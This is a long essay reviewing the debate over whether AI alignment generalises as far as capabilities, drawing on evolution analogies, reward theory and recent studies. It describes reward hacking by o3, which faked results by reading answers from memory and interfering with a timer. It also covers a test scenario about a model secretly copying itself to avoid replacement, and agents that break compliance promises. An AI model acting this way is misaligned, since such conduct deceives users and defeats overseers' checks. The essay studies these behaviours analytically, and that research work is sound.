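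A pointer could require very little information. If a network distinguishes a million concepts, picking one out takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The list includes some evidence from the money and data used in training. OpenAI spent millions of dollars training GPT-3, an early large language model, but developers needed only thousands to tune it to summarise text. Language models need billions of tokens to become competent, then only thousands of pieces of human feedback to apply that competence to a task. The list also includes instruction training as a case where one method improved both capability and alignment.

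In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes summarises the view of Millidge and Quintin Pope that an AI's preferences can extend beyond its skills. Byrnes, for example, is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. On this view, if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do, and the AI can check with them or hold back when it is unsure. Pope's main argument is about human evolution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) quotes a passage in which Pope expects alignment techniques to mostly survive the jumps in capability that he thinks plausible.

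Byrnes himself leans towards pessimism. He acts on his opinion of super-plagues because he already cares about the people who would die. Similarly, an AI that robustly wanted to be helpful or obedient could apply that wish in many new situations. Pessimists doubt the wish would be robust once the AI had new ideas and options.

The pointer argument also has a problem. A language model is likely to have concepts of both "what people want" and "what raters will approve of", and either might take about 20 bits to pick out. Training that does not distinguish between them could just as easily direct the system to the wrong one. Needing so few bits would therefore show that alignment is feasible, but developers would still need evidence about which concept the system had adopted. In support of the pointer argument, one commentator on the dispute argues that goals tied to abstract concepts should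 generalise better than goals tied to simple sensations. A person who likes sweetness can be satisfied by a sweetener, whereas a person who wants to be well nourished will ask what is in the food.

### Preference training and oversight

Pessimists say that reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. According to the list from 2022, however, preference data does correct wrong goals, perhaps just as strongly. Developers already put great effort into collecting examples of safe behaviour, partly to prevent deception and harm on an ordinary scale. As models improve, they can help produce better examples. This data might eventually be large and varied enough to constrain even a system with superhuman abilities.

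More data does not remove the errors that raters share, so this argument also depends on improving the ratings themselves. The list suggests using the AI's own abilities for this. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate another AI's work. If either method succeeds, every gain in capability also improves supervision. Overseers can also inspect a system's internal workings and test it in simulated situations, while the system cannot do the same to them.

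One defender of these methods granted that fooling people might be easier than helping them see through a deception, but did not think this was obvious. The researcher who raised the point about inconsistent preferences replied that a hostile system would look for the cases where people are easiest to fool, so AI assistance would have to work in almost all of them. The assistants are no easier to train either, because developers can teach them what counts as help only through human feedback. Neither side offered measurements.

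Another argument on the list is that capability may never jump. AI companies work hard on every field that brings in money, including bioengineering and AI research, so they may leave few abilities for a new system to gain all at once. If progress is smooth, developers can test and improve each technique on a slightly weaker system before they rely on it.

### Minds that do not plan perfectly

Soares treats a system's goal as a setting that could take any value while its skills stay the same. That is true of an ideal planner that compares every possible plan, but no real system can do this. A plan of 20 steps with 10 options at each step has 10^20 possible versions, so real systems must use shortcuts. The list from 2022 suggests that systems built this way may have no clear division between goals and skills. Their reasons to resist shutdown or gather power might then be much weaker than the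 theory of ideal planners implies, and they might be easier to align.

Capability may not require strong goals. People, for example, care about many things and seldom pursue one simple objective to the limit. Developers can also build tools that simulate physics or design chips, fields too narrow for any goals of the tools' own to matter. According to the list, such tools could earn enough that companies would find it easier to agree not to build more dangerous systems.

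These points concern goals and conduct, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by alignment. If they are correct, a system with imperfect values is likely to do less harm, but they would not show that good values generalise far. They are also conjectures, and companies have not limited themselves to building narrow tools. A model that works on a task for hours is pursuing an objective in some sense, though it needn't have a single purpose that overrides everything else.

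### Reward as a way of shaping thought

In much of the debate about feedback, people assume that a feedback signal has to be safe to maximise. The researcher who doubted AI assistance argued that human approval would fail as a signal if it were optimised hard enough, and that no feedback signal could by itself align a strong optimiser. Alex Turner, who had criticised this way of thinking about reward in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, strongly disagreed.

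In Turner's view, reward changes a network during training by strengthening the computations that led to a rewarded action and weakening others. The trained system need not want reward, or even know where it comes from. His essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such an agent by default.

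Turner illustrated the point with an AI that says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. Its trainer catches and penalises the lie, which weakens whatever reasoning produced it. That reasoning may have been a prediction that a human would lie in that position. The AI might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something completely alien. Turner thinks the useful question is how to give feedback that reliably strengthens the right kind of thinking. A feedback signal could do that even if an agent maximising it would be disastrous.

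The compiler of the list replied that this depends on what repeated selection for high scores produces. If training works well enough, it ought to produce a mind that understands where its feedback comes from and pursues more of it, because such a mind would score best. Turner answered that people, the only general intelligence available for comparison, learn by reinforcement throughout their lives and may value the feeling of reward, but don't generally make it their aim. The compiler conceded that the argument depended heavily on the condition "if your optimiser worked", and wondered whether AI training might be a stronger optimiser than the process that shaped people. After further discussion, Turner agreed that developers cannot achieve alignment by watching whether an AI behaves well and adjusting its training without some theory of what the behaviour means.

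In 2023, Turner added a note to the essay limiting its argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without planning through a model of the world. These include PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, so the argument applies to much language-model training, but not to a system that searches for high-scoring plans. Some critics reject it even for language models, because these models sometimes exploit errors in how their work is scored. If Turner is right, a system trained on an imperfect reward won't necessarily pursue that reward. But he doesn't claim that the system will learn the intended values instead, as his example of the dog-hating AI shows.

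### What Millidge leaves open

Millidge concludes that AI systems are increasingly unlikely to fail to understand human values as they become more capable. This is narrower than the claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and Soares could accept it. The two still disagree about how hard it is to get a system that understands human values to be motivated by them.

Millidge admits some uncertainty about this. He considers it trivial to make an agent pursue a given goal if it plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. But he expects advanced systems to combine such planning with habits learned directly from reward, and he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the habitual part. He connects this with his incomplete understanding of how motivation and reward work in the human brain.

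He also considers the choice of values unsettled. Developers might combine many people's preferences or try to write down a set of universal values, and having an accurate judge would not determine which they should do.

Millidge also concedes that a reward model can generalise well and still have weak points that a policy could find. The danger is greatest when developers train the policy directly against the reward model without constraining the policy, and when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. He noted in 2024 that policies typically were much more powerful. This follows from the small size of reward models, which he counts in favour of his case.

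## Does human evolution support the claim?

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their claim with human evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who reproduced successfully. Their descendants can fly to the Moon, although selection never rewarded anyone for building rockets, and they also use contraception. In this account, human capabilities generalised far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, but human devotion to reproduction did not. If the comparison with AI is fair, an AI's capabilities may likewise generalise further than its alignment.

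### Fitness and the analogy

An animal's fitness, in the simplest definition, is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) uses moths as an example. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% survive to breed, its fitness is 3. If a gene for darker wings raises survival to 1.33% in a sooty city, its carriers have a fitness of 4. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, after seven generations there are about 7.5 dark moths, or (4/3)^7, for every lighter one, so dark moths make up almost 90% of the population.

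Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the copies of a gene that its carrier helps relatives pass on. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains that relatedness here means shared variation within a breeding population. By that measure, your sister is one-half related to you, and her children are one-quarter related. A woman who gives up one child of her own to help her sister raise three more therefore loses one-half and gains three-quarters in inclusive fitness.

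Nobody evolved a wish to maximise this quantity. The concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old, so for almost all of human history nobody could have had it as a goal. Instead, people evolved desires that usually led to offspring. Robert Wright says in *The Moral Animal* (quoted in Econlib, 2010) that selection made people love sex and then love the resulting children, without necessarily making them want children in advance. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, human taste buds suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and now they lead people to cheap chocolate.

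Soares stresses that an ape cannot reason about fitness, so it can only serve fitness through its hunger and lust. Humans can now reason about fitness, but learning evolutionary theory doesn't make them adopt it as their purpose. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour stayed in line with fitness long after farming began, then departed from it when a lot of technology arrived quickly.

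Developers may have an option that evolution lacked, because a language model already has a concept of what people want, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human history gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. He attributes the jump in human abilities to a peculiarity of evolution, which passes on animals' genes but not what they learn during their lives. Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second makes over a billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

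On this account, humans advanced quickly because they stopped losing nearly everything they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep the result. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but he thinks that is a different mechanism and should be studied in AI systems rather than in human evolution.

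Mowshowitz thinks the mechanisms are more alike. He compares AI systems that help train other AI systems to people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that seek out new training data to people creating a culture for their children to learn from. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to worry less about AI. The history that did occur must therefore be some reason to worry more.

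In the comments on Mowshowitz's response, Pope answered in terms of probability. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some general feature of optimisation produces sharp left turns, and that this feature would have made the human one certain. Observing the human jump should raise your estimate to 83% if the jump had only a 5% chance of happening without the feature, but should leave it at 20% if culture made the jump certain anyway. Pope holds something close to the second view and attributes the first to Soares. Mowshowitz's counterfactual shows that human history is some evidence unless culture made the jump inevitable, but the evidence may be very weak. If culture made the jump 90% likely anyway, your estimate would rise only to 22%. Mowshowitz conceded that if the jump was bound to happen, people should argue about the underlying mechanisms and stop citing the event.

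Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation is incomplete, because progress requires people to pick out good ideas and build on them as well as pass them on.

Pope separately objects to the half of the analogy that concerns goals. A person born today learns from modern surroundings from birth, so comparing that person with an ancient forager amounts to comparing two training runs on different data, not watching one trained system go wrong in a new setting. This is a good reason not to treat contraception as an example of a finished model failing after release. Mowshowitz replies that this is hardly reassuring, because developers keep training new and more capable systems on new data with new methods. If goals depend so heavily on the details of training, good results with one system may not carry over to its successor.

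### Have people drifted from the target?

The analogy also assumes that people have departed from what evolution selected for. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares supports this with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to adjust your appeal to potential mates so that the change doesn't reduce it. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also doubts that you would stop loving your children if they swapped their genomes for silicon.

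Evolutionary psychologists largely agree with him, according to a commenter on the essay. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that people make decisions by maximising fitness. They proposed instead that people have many specialised adaptations for tracking things like food, mates and kin.

Soares separates this modest claim from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued human good only in the way that people value fitness. People love their children, so human values and fitness overlap. But he expects a powerful optimiser to magnify any mismatch, because two similar standards can have very different best outcomes. His thought experiments support the modest claim well, but they don't show how large the mismatch would be in an AI.

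Sotala disputes that fitness was ever the target. In his example, a breeder selects moths for pale wings, and the gene for paleness ends up with a fitness of 45 and the gene for darkness with 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. He argues that natural selection works the same way, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Pale moths were the norm in England until factory pollution blackened the cities and gave dark moths better camouflage. When the pollution cleared, pale moths became the norm again.

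If selection targeted particular traits, people still have many of them. They want sex and children, and they look after the children they have. They also want other things, as they always did. Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He also cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children. He concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that alignment lasts as capabilities grow.

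A commenter objected that each wing colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes the target better than any colour does. Sotala's description is also less comforting when applied to AI, where the counterpart of a selected trait is whatever scored well in training. If raters rewarded flattery, a model that kept flattering people in every new setting would fit Sotala's pattern, but its developers would still have failed to align it.

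In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) judges the outcome of human evolution by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, he says, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, he would expect to find ruins of earlier, extinct civilisations, and he knows of none. He admits that this evidence is biased, since a species that had died out this way could not observe its own extinction. His measure does suit Yudkowsky's low standard of alignment, since in this analogy a world with no human genes left corresponds to human extinction.

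The main objection to Cannell is that selection increases a gene's share of the population, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces how many offspring everyone has. The gene will spread through the whole species even if this drives the species extinct.

Cannell and a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, debated the question in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are keen to donate sperm, even though it is an easy way to spread their genes. Cannell answered that many individuals in most species leave no offspring, that selection works through such failures, and that only the species' overall score matters. TekhneMakre regarded the large human population as a side effect of technology that people wanted for other reasons, and expected people to score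 very badly on fitness once they could shape the future as they liked. Cannell replied that this prediction assumed the outcome in dispute.

Cannell also said his analogy would have to change if the first advanced AI suddenly took over the world. The right comparison would then be with a single medieval person who took over by magic. He gave a 50–90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of fitness, and acknowledged that the same odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster.

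Katja Grace (2024) gives the broadest description of the target in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*. She suggests that selection favours whatever tends to exist, and that humans have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading across galaxies. She finds it remarkable that crude urges suited to life 200,000 years ago could lead to this. One commenter was unsurprised, because survival helps with almost any goal.

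| Description of the target | Have people kept to it? |
|---|---|
| Each person's conscious goal is to spread their own genes (Soares) | No, with rare exceptions |
| Each person raises their genes' share of the next generation as far as they can (TekhneMakre) | Mostly no |
| People want sex, want children and care for them (Sotala) | Largely yes |
| There are many copies of human genes (Cannell) | Yes, so far |
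| Humanity continues to exist (Grace) | Yes, so far |

Biology does not settle which row is right, because past selection fits both. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other material, that would count as a success under Grace's description but a failure under one that specifies DNA.

The favourable rows are a weak guide to AI for another reason. People wanted to survive and prosper for their own reasons, and the population grew as a result. Human welfare may not serve an AI's goals in the same way, so an AI would need some other reason to protect it.

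### The designer who returns after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, and he replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who builds humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. She tests groups of them in that environment and adjusts the design until they do well. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

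In this version, a programmer corresponds to Ev, the programmer's reward function to the innate drives, and the AI's training to a person's learning. People do things Ev did not expect. They eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and nobody spends their life savings to become a sperm donor. Ev could not make fitness an explicit goal. This hardly mattered while people lived as they had in her tests, but it mattered more once they could invent new things to want and new ways to get them.

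Byrnes leaves open whether Ev would be pleased, since several different aims could have led her to the same design. His story therefore avoids much of the dispute over evolution's true target, because Ev failed to foresee what her creations would want, whatever her own aim was. The story also answers part of Pope's objection, because the surprises didn't all come from the arrival of culture. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would shock Ev even more.

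One might object that Ev should have foreseen much of this, because anyone who gives people a taste for sugar should expect them to make sweets. Byrnes hopes that AI developers will have more foresight, but he points out that an advanced AI's options will include ideas no one has ever had.

The greatest difference is that Ev was absent, whereas developers can test and inspect an AI, watch it after release, and retrain or withdraw it if they dislike what they see. If Ev had visited every ten years, she could have noticed the first confectioners and weakened the taste for sugar.

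Byrnes favours testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence. He notes that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet has little idea what humanity will be like in the future. He takes continuing supervision more seriously, which would help for as long as people could understand what the AI was doing and respond before it changed again. Mowshowitz observes that speed matters in the human case too. Survival and reproduction have always limited culture, keeping monastic communities small, for example, but they did so more effectively when culture changed slowly compared with a human lifetime.

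### What one case can support

Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one result and produce a generally intelligent being that pursues another, even after that being understands what the process selected for. So developers cannot assume that enough training towards a goal will make a system adopt it. This conclusion holds even if people score well on Cannell's measure or Grace's, because it depends on what people are trying to do.

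A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The chance of seeing this outcome in one case would be 50% if half of all such processes ended this way, and still 10% if only a tenth did. This also assumes that human evolution is a fair sample of the ways people might train AI, and Pope gives good reasons to doubt that.

Human evolution also doesn't establish how far an AI would stray. In a discussion below his essay, Sotala accepted a weak form of the argument, that behaviour may continue in a new setting where it no longer serves its original purpose, so developers have no particular reason to expect an AI's behaviour to keep serving theirs. He rejected the strong form, in which an AI's behaviour would by default depart from the intended goal until it was practically unrecognisable. Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to the strong form to predict catastrophe. They have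 to support it with their arguments about how training shapes beliefs and goals, because the human record is compatible with a much smaller departure.

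## Does knowing what people value lead a system to act on it?

People eventually worked out what natural selection had favoured, but most went on living as before. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal about human values in pretraining, before developers train it to help anyone. If that knowledge came to govern its actions, the model could behave well in every situation it understands.

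### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger more hopeful about alignment. His argument concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is how to obtain a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would. He didn't claim that they had expected AI to misunderstand people.

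A system could understand human values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use what it knew. GPT-4, however, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. In principle, they could then make a separate optimiser pursue whatever the model scored highly. He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about human values.

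Barnett cited MIRI's older writing to show that its researchers had considered this difficult. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes their mother were out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's order to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

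Barnett guessed that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to understand language only shortly before AGI, too late for this to help with alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

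### Prediction and preference

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He considers prediction straightforward in theory, but thinks shaping preferences is hard. He argues that the complexity of human values matters because it is harder and more dangerous to give an AI complicated preferences than simple ones. He compares getting those values into the AI's predictions to giving a perpetual motion machine smoother ball bearings, which it might need but which would not remove the main obstacle to building it.

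Barnett quotes a similar statement from Soares, who recalled people arguing that an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia and from watching people, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Soares had taken this position before GPT-4 came out, in his 2022 essay on the sharp left turn. He wrote that working out how to aim an AGI at all looked harder than working out where to aim it, and he called a language model's skill at moral questions "not much evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment". He said he was stating this in advance partly so that he could refer back to it when people asked him to change his mind. So he didn't invent the distinction to explain GPT-4 away, though that doesn't show the distinction is as important as he thinks.

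A commenter asked why MIRI had relied so much on examples like the cauldron. Bensinger replied that even for a small task, it is hard to define preferences that an AI could maximise without serious side effects, however well the AI understands the word "cauldron". He asked for concrete ways that good language skills would help people control a superintelligence. Another commenter suggested making AI systems reason in written language that people can read. Bensinger doubted that this solved a major part of the problem. He conceded, though, that MIRI should have said more about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers chose.

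Barnett's side also replied that once a usable judge exists, an AI needs to care only about what the judge approves of, and a short piece of code can consult the judge. A critic answered that an equally short program could call a random phone number and ask a stranger what is good. Another commenter thought this comparison was unfair, because the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model's knowledge of values is in the same network that makes its decisions.

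Barnett is right that a judge people can consult is useful, and the older essays do read as though obtaining one would be hard. But Barnett and his critics agree that good moral answers don't show what an AI cares about. In a later restatement, Barnett relied less on answers and more on behaviour, pointing out that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This is evidence about alignment itself, at least for ordinary tasks. One of his critics, Vojta Kovarik, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said that the problem had always been to make powerful AI systems care robustly.

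### What training would have to do

The optimists' best answer is that training has to change only a little in the model. Suppose an assistant that keeps a company's accounts already has a concept of fraud from pretraining. When it gets a low score for inventing a sale, gradient descent only has to give that concept more influence over what the assistant does. Language models may need even less change, because they act by producing text, so there is little difference between predicting a helpful reply and giving one.

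If training reliably changes how a model behaves, that is at least some evidence that it changes what moves the model to act. A pessimist might say that the model still only predicts human preferences and does not share them, but one commenter on Barnett's essay asked how anyone could know that. The pessimist needs evidence about the model's inner workings to show it.

But for the short route to work, training has to strengthen the concept of fraud rather than the concept of what an auditor would notice. An alignment researcher pointed out in the same discussion that a richer model of the world doesn't necessarily help, because it makes every goal easier to specify, including the unwanted ones. Suppose better knowledge cuts the description of the intended goal from 60 bits to 20, and that of a rival goal from 55 to 15. Under the idealised preference for short descriptions, the rival is 2^5,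 or 32, times as likely as the intended goal both before and after the change.

Another commenter, 1a3orn, thought developers could deal with this by testing good conduct in half of the training examples and giving more detailed feedback as the model improved. A model that had learned never to lie would lose points for telling the truth to Nazis looking for someone in hiding, and would learn the exception. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its programmers will help it do so. It would pass every such test, so nothing in the training would select against it. His example shows that good scores cannot prove a system has the intended goal, but it does not show how often training would produce such a system.

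Training also has to connect knowing what people value to acting on it in the situations that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the leading alignment methods usually take a single short request and compare short answers to it, while training in tool use mostly aims to make models more capable. A model could therefore learn to say in conversation that fraud is wrong, and separately learn to do whatever gets a long task finished.

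### Good answers and good conduct

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that questionnaires can reveal how an AI agent will behave. In a typical questionnaire, a model reads a short description of a situation, then judges an action or describes what it would do. An agent is the same model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information, keeps a memory and carries out its commands.

They give the example of a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire tells the model it has found an email about its retirement and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. The agent instead receives a stream of workplace material, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the new model. Nobody tells it that this is a moral test or lists its options. It has to notice what is at stake and build its response from many small actions, some of which may look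 harmless.

Much of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument rests on these differences rather than on an experiment of their own. Some of the results they cite show only that scaffolds make models more capable, which is little evidence about values. Others are directly relevant. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests as agents. After researchers applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. They also accept that questionnaires can measure how well a model predicts human ethical judgements, so their criticism doesn't undermine Barnett's evidence that models know what people value.

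Researchers can test this more directly by asking an agent that has cheated about what it just did. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such tests of o3, an OpenAI model. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

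On some other tasks, o3 reliably described its cheating as fitting the user's intention, so its conduct did not always contradict its judgement. An early version of o3 also cheated in only 0.7% of runs on METR's general collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, possibly because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On one of these tasks, it eventually cheated in every run.

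An answer given afterwards doesn't show that the model was using that knowledge while it planned, so METR also tried giving o3 the information beforehand, with 20 runs for each version of the instructions. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with real research, it cheated in 14 of 20. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The model may also have disbelieved the story or treated the task as a game. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a model can know what its user wants and still do something else, even after being reminded.

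The gap is smaller in some settings. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents' promises to follow instructions against their behaviour under pressure, and found that all three models tested promised strong or absolute compliance in every run. Gemma broke the promise in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Because the agents made the same promise every time, it could not be used to predict which runs would go wrong.

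### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Researchers have often found that language models' stated preferences differ from their choices, according to the review in *Mind the Gap* (2026). In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's account of its own behaviour contains any information specific to that model. They studied twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on nine evaluations of conduct such as lying, cheating and giving in to pressure.

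In one evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject when a user disagreed. They asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the model's behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all. The researchers also asked each model the same questions about AI agents in general.

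| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
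| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models seem able to predict roughly how AI assistants behave, but little about how they themselves differ. Their predictions also favour themselves. Where a high rate of some behaviour was harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When the researchers presented a choice as a conflict between values the model had stated, the correlation was still only 0.09.

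These results measure how well models predict their own conduct, which is different from judging it. People can sincerely value patience and still be wrong about when they will lose their temper. The correlation also ignores how close the predictions are on average. A model that says it would never lie scores zero even if it lies in only 1% of cases, because its prediction never varies. Blandfort and Pawar cite other studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings. Their own findings are evidence against relying on a model's predictions of its behaviour, but they don't show that its values have no influence on that behaviour.

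### Testing for a causal link

Close agreement between a model's judgements and its conduct would not show that one causes the other, because the same safety training might improve both separately. The models that give the best moral answers would then also behave best, even though none of them used its moral knowledge when it acted.

Researchers could test whether knowing what a user wants leads an agent to act on it by changing only that knowledge. They would look for a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that distinguishes actions the user wants from actions the user doesn't. Then they would strengthen or erase that pattern while the agent worked on a task where it could cheat. Suppose the agent normally cheats in 60% of runs, but in only 20% when they strengthen the pattern. If adding a random pattern of the same size leaves the rate at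 60%, the agent's knowledge of what the user wants probably affects its conduct. They would also have to check that the agent could still do the task, because a damaged agent might be unable to cheat.

An agent that understood its users better might instead use that knowledge to hide its cheating from them, so researchers would have to examine everything the agent did, not just count the times someone caught it.

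Simpler experiments change the model's instructions or training. METR's warnings to o3 had almost no effect. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers, has had more success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which it made models refuse more harmful requests and act covertly much less often. These results support the optimists' view that training can get a model to act on what it knows. But the training also changes other things about the model, so the results don't isolate the cause.

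Interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, could provide a more exact test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the kinds of data such a test needs: agents' actions, their activations and the outcomes of interventions. Researchers can already change some behaviours by adding a pattern to a model's activations, but this shows only the effect of the added pattern. The model's own moral knowledge may not have the same influence in ordinary use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers don't yet understand models' internals well enough to assess safety rigorously from them. Developers therefore cannot yet use interpretability to determine whether a model's knowledge of human values will govern what it does in an unfamiliar situation.

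## Is judging easier than producing?

Until interpretability improves, developers have to judge an AI mainly by its work. Millidge expects this to go well because he thinks judging is easier than producing almost everywhere. He supports this partly with complexity theory, where the idea has an exact form.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

A logical formula might have 50 variables, each either true or false, and 200 conditions such as "x4 is true, or x19 is false, or x33 is true". An assignment of values works only if it meets every condition. There are 2^50 (about 10^15) possible assignments, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take up to 13 days to find one that works. But you can check that a given assignment works by looking up at most 600 values.

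This problem belongs to a class called NP. Informally, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether any assignment works, and the evidence is an assignment that works. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If the two classes do differ, some questions have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

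This supports Millidge less than it may seem to, because a problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check. The theory doesn't show how many of the problems people care about have this property. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example of one that doesn't. It's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

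Critics of the example reply that the judge can ask for a proof along with the program, or send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also hands over the factors, the check is easy. Whether judging is easier therefore depends on what evidence the producer can supply, and on whether the judge can reasonably refuse work that comes without it.

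A judge who is as able as the producer can also ignore the submission and redo the work. People who oversee an AI more capable than themselves don't have this option.

### Claims that nothing goes wrong

A single working assignment would refute the claim that no assignment satisfies the formula, but nobody knows of a type of short proof that would confirm every true claim of this sort. In the worst case, proofs by the known methods grow enormously with the size of the formula, because they have to rule out every assignment.

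The claim that a plan has no harmful effect has the same form, since it covers everything the plan might do in any circumstances. One harmful effect disproves it, but a list of a thousand harmless effects doesn't prove it. Before developers give an AI great power, they need some assurance that nothing will go badly wrong, and claims of that kind have no short proof in general.

However, these results are about the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no quick method solves every instance, even if most instances people meet are easy. Modern software would solve the 50-variable formula in a fraction of a second. Many claims that something never happens also have short proofs. For example, a program without loops or calls to itself never runs forever.

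Engineers often avoid hard checks by limiting what they have to check. For example, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that controls a web page, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler notation with no harmful commands. AI developers could similarly accept only plans they know how to check, though they would lose any good plans they can't check.

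Typical cases are a poor guide if the producer is trying to deceive the judge, because it will look for unusual ones. Training a producer against a judge can also push it towards such cases, even if it has no intent to deceive.

### What the judge gets to see

People use "judging an outcome" for several tasks that require very different amounts of prediction. Suppose an AI manages a town's water supply.

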